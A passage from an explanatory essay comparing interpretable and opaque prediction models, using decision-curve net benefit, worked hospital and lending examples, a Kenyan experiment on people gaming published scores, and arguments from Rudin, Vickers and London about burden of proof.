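where n is the number of patients and p is the threshold, the lowest risk at which someone would choose to act. Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019), in *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, give the example of a doctor who would do no more than 10 biopsies to find one aggressive prostate cancer. That doctor's threshold is 10%. At a risk of exactly 10% the doctor has no preference either way, so one chance in ten of finding a cancer must be worth nine chances in ten of an unnecessary biopsy. A missed cancer is then 9 times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy, and each false alarm cancels a ninth of a true one.

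The next table gives the net benefit for the invented hospital, multiplied by 10,000 so that each unit equals one patient caught with no false alarms. It adds a version of the opaque model with a lower cut-off.

| Policy | Caught | False alarms | Threshold 5% | Threshold 10% | Threshold 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No alarms | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Alarm for everyone | 500 | 9,500 | 0 | −556 | −1,875 |
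| Simple score | 350 | 1,650 | 263 | 167 | −63 |
| Opaque model | 365 | 1,635 | 279 | 183 | −44 |
| Opaque model, lower cut-off | 390 | 2,010 | 284 | 167 | −113 |

Compared with the simple score, the lower cut-off gives 40 more catches and 360 more false alarms, or 9 extra false alarms for each extra catch. A hospital with a 10% threshold should be indifferent between the two, and one with a 5% threshold should prefer the lower cut-off. At 20%, every policy that uses a model is worse than having no alarms, because fewer than 1 in 5 alarms are correct, so a hospital with that threshold should raise its cut-offs before it compares models. A decision curve plots such figures over all reasonable thresholds. If one model's curve is highest across that range, people with different preferences can still agree to use it.

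The break-even stays at 25 points under this method. The number of alarms is fixed at 2,000, so each case that is no longer caught adds one false alarm. At a 10% threshold, this increases both the gain and the harm by a ninth.

Net benefit can also include the burden of collecting a model's inputs. Suppose the opaque model needs an extra blood test from every patient. Its advantage at the 10% threshold is about 17 patients in 10,000, or one for every 600 tested. If the hospital thinks 600 blood tests are too many to catch one more patient, it should keep the simple score.

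The hospital could also try to improve the simple score first. *Learning an Interpretable Risk Scoring System for Maximizing Decision Net Benefit* (Chi and Birbil, 2026) describes a method that chooses small whole-number points to maximize net benefit over a set of thresholds, with a penalty for each predictor used. Unlike ordinary fitting methods, which treat all errors in predicted risk alike, it concentrates on errors that would change a decision. The paper reports that the method matched or outperformed logistic regression, decision trees and earlier methods for building scores on eight public datasets and a large set of credit records. It doesn't compare the method with boosted trees, so the improved score may not recover the missing 15 patients.

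### Whose losses count

The threshold is a value judgment, and the people who set it may not be the ones harmed by it. Suppose the same figures describe 10,000 loan applications, of which 500 would end in default, and each model refuses 2,000 people. If a default costs the lender 9 times what it earns on a good loan, the lender's threshold is 10%, and both models are well worth using.

Wrongly refused applicants also lose something. If a regulator counted their loss as equal to the lender's lost profit, each wrong refusal would cancel two ninths of an avoided default. The net benefit would fall from 167 to −17 for the simple score and from 183 to 2 for the opaque model. Counting the applicants' losses changes the net benefit about ten times as much as switching models does.

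Arithmetic can't resolve such a disagreement, but visible weights can make it easier to settle, as they did in the dispute over which bullet Denver's police should use. At the public hearings, both sides had argued for or against particular bullets, which mixed up what a bullet should do with what each bullet did. The score that settled the dispute gave equal weight to three criteria: the chance that someone hit in the torso couldn't shoot back, the chance of serious injury, and the chance of harm to bystanders.

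The winning bullet was better than the old one on all three criteria and less likely to injure than the one the police had recommended. Dawes reports that all parties accepted it.

The equal weights in effect gave safety roughly twice the weight of stopping power, because they counted injury and harm to bystanders separately. The ballistics experts' ratings for the two were almost perfectly correlated, since both depended on how deeply a bullet penetrated. Because the weights were open, anyone who objected could have pointed this out and recalculated the result. Agreement was also easier because nobody had to accept a bullet that was worse than the old one in any respect. A lender that refuses fewer people, by contrast, has to accept more defaults, even if it publishes its weights.

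### Contesting a refusal

In the break-even calculation, a wrongly refused applicant is one of 1,650 false alarms. She may reasonably want more than good average results, including a chance to show that the lender is wrong about her.

Zhong and colleagues propose a compromise for lenders that use a readable rule but don't want competitors to copy it. Their method gives the condition that caused the refusal and adds other true facts about the applicant so that the explanation fits as few other people as possible. For example, the lender with the 5,000 income limit gave a 19-year-old's age as part of the reason. If 1,000 past applicants had incomes under the limit and only 60 of them were 20 or younger, the explanation reveals the lender's decision for 60 people instead of 1,000. The method also reuses old explanations where they fit, so a competitor who submits thousands of made-up applications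 learns the rule more slowly.

With this explanation, the applicant can prove that the lender recorded her income incorrectly. But she can't tell that the lender would also refuse her at 30, and she can't argue that the 5,000 limit is too high, because she doesn't know that it is the whole rule. A regulator who can see the full rule could make that argument for her. If the lender wants to keep its rule private, this is probably the least it should offer.

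### Gaming a published score

Lenders also worry that applicants who know the rule will change their behavior to get a better score. *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2025) tested how much this matters with 1,557 people in Kenya. Participants installed an app that recorded how they used their phones, much as digital lenders' apps do there. In some weeks it offered them up to 1,000 shillings (about $10) if it classified them as, say, having a high income. Some people saw only the offer, and others also saw the rule's weights and a calculator for their payment.

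The standard rule for income paid 0.625 cents for each call made, took away 0.395 cents for each text sent, and paid a little for each text received. To predict how people would respond, the researchers assumed that changing a behavior by an amount Δ costs a person $c\Delta^2/2$. If each unit earns β, the person gains most by choosing

$$\Delta = \frac{\beta}{c}.$$

The researchers estimated c by paying people to change one behavior at a time. The value of c was 0.035 for texts sent and 0.48 for calls made, so a typical person who knew the rule would be expected to send about 11 fewer texts a week but make only about one more call. The researchers then fitted a second rule that allowed for these responses. This rule put almost three quarters less weight on texts sent and none on texts received.

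| Rule, averaged over all the traits the app guessed | Typical error in payments |
|---|---|
| Standard, secret | $3.78 |
| Standard, published | $4.64 |
| Adjusted for gaming, published | $4.13 |

Publishing the standard rule raised its error by 23%. The adjusted rule, when published, had an error 9% higher than the secret standard rule, with a 95% confidence interval from about 1% to 18%. A lender can therefore avoid much of the added error, but it has to run experiments to learn which behaviors are easy to fake. All the rules were weighted sums of at most three inputs, so the experiment measures how publishing a rule affects its error and doesn't compare simple models with complex ones. People might also try harder to get a real loan than to earn a few dollars.

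Keeping a decision rule secret does not reliably stop people from gaming it. Björkegren and colleagues cite a report of a fraudster who used 30 SIM cards to work out a lender's secret rule, then took $30,000 in one day. Shao, Xie and Yang (2025) show in *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?* that hiding a rule from people who try to game it can make the decision-maker's results worse.

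Rudin argues that a rule people can game was probably badly designed, since improving a credit score ought to mean becoming a better borrower. The argument holds for an input such as paying off debt, but not for the number of texts someone sends. Welfare agencies have a harder problem because they often have to rely on what people report. *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2020), an earlier version of the Kenyan paper, cites a study in which a census question about flat-screen televisions led people to underreport ownership by 16% in a later survey, apparently to look poorer.

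In the lending example, suppose applicants game the published simple score, so that it catches 335 cases instead of 350. The opaque model's lead doubles to 30, and the break-even difference rises to 50 points. Gaming is much less of a concern for the hospital, because patients can't easily fake a low oxygen level.

### Who has to prove what

One year of data isn't enough to establish the gain of 15 that the hospital has so far treated as known. Suppose the models disagree about 65 of the 500 deteriorating patients, with 40 caught only by the opaque model and 25 only by the simple score. The standard error of the difference is about the square root of 65, or 8, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about −1 to 31. After a second year with the same results, the total gain would be 30, with an interval from about 8 to 52.

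Rudin suggests that, for certain high-stakes decisions, nobody should be allowed to use an opaque model if an interpretable one performs equally well. Sellers of opaque models would have to show that no interpretable model does. After one year the seller couldn't rule out a tie, so under a strict reading the hospital would have to use the simple score. After two years the hospital could use the opaque model, even if faults in that model took 18 months to find. Rudin's proposal doesn't define "equally well", and in a close case like this one the definition determines the result. The proposal also covers only accuracy, so it doesn't account for people finding faults sooner in an interpretable model.

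Her weaker proposal would only require anyone introducing a black box to report how accurate interpretable models are. The hospital would see both figures, 350 and 365, and could choose either model. This would still help, because the seller would have to make a serious attempt at a simple model, and critics could check that attempt.

Vickers and colleagues would put less weight on statistical significance. If one bus route has averaged 30 minutes and another 35, a person in a hurry should take the first, even if the difference could be due to chance. By that reasoning the hospital should choose the opaque model after the first year, unless it costs more to run or its faults last too long.

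The philosopher Alex London makes the strongest case for opaque models in medicine. Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, while a plausible theory about how cancer spreads led surgeons to perform radical mastectomies that trials later showed to be unnecessary. Because medical explanations are so often incomplete or wrong, London argues that careful testing of results matters more than explanation, and he calls a blanket preference for simpler models a "lethal prejudice". If tests confirmed that the opaque model would find 15 more patients a year, his argument would favor using it, even without an explanation of its predictions.

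But results should be judged in actual use, including the periods when a model is faulty. If the opaque model's faults last 18 months, the simple score catches 4 more patients a year, so London's own emphasis on results favors the simple score. Unlike an aspirin tablet, a model can also behave differently after a hospital updates its software, so it needs repeated testing.

Tests on past records also miss some faults. In a case that London discusses, a neural network predicted deaths from pneumonia more accurately than the alternatives, but rated patients with asthma as lower risk than other patients. In the records they died less often because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care. A test on those records would have counted the low risk scores as correct. If a hospital had used the scores to decide who needed intensive care, asthmatic patients could have died. The researchers,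 led by Rich Caruana, preferred a less accurate model whose weight for asthma they could see and correct.
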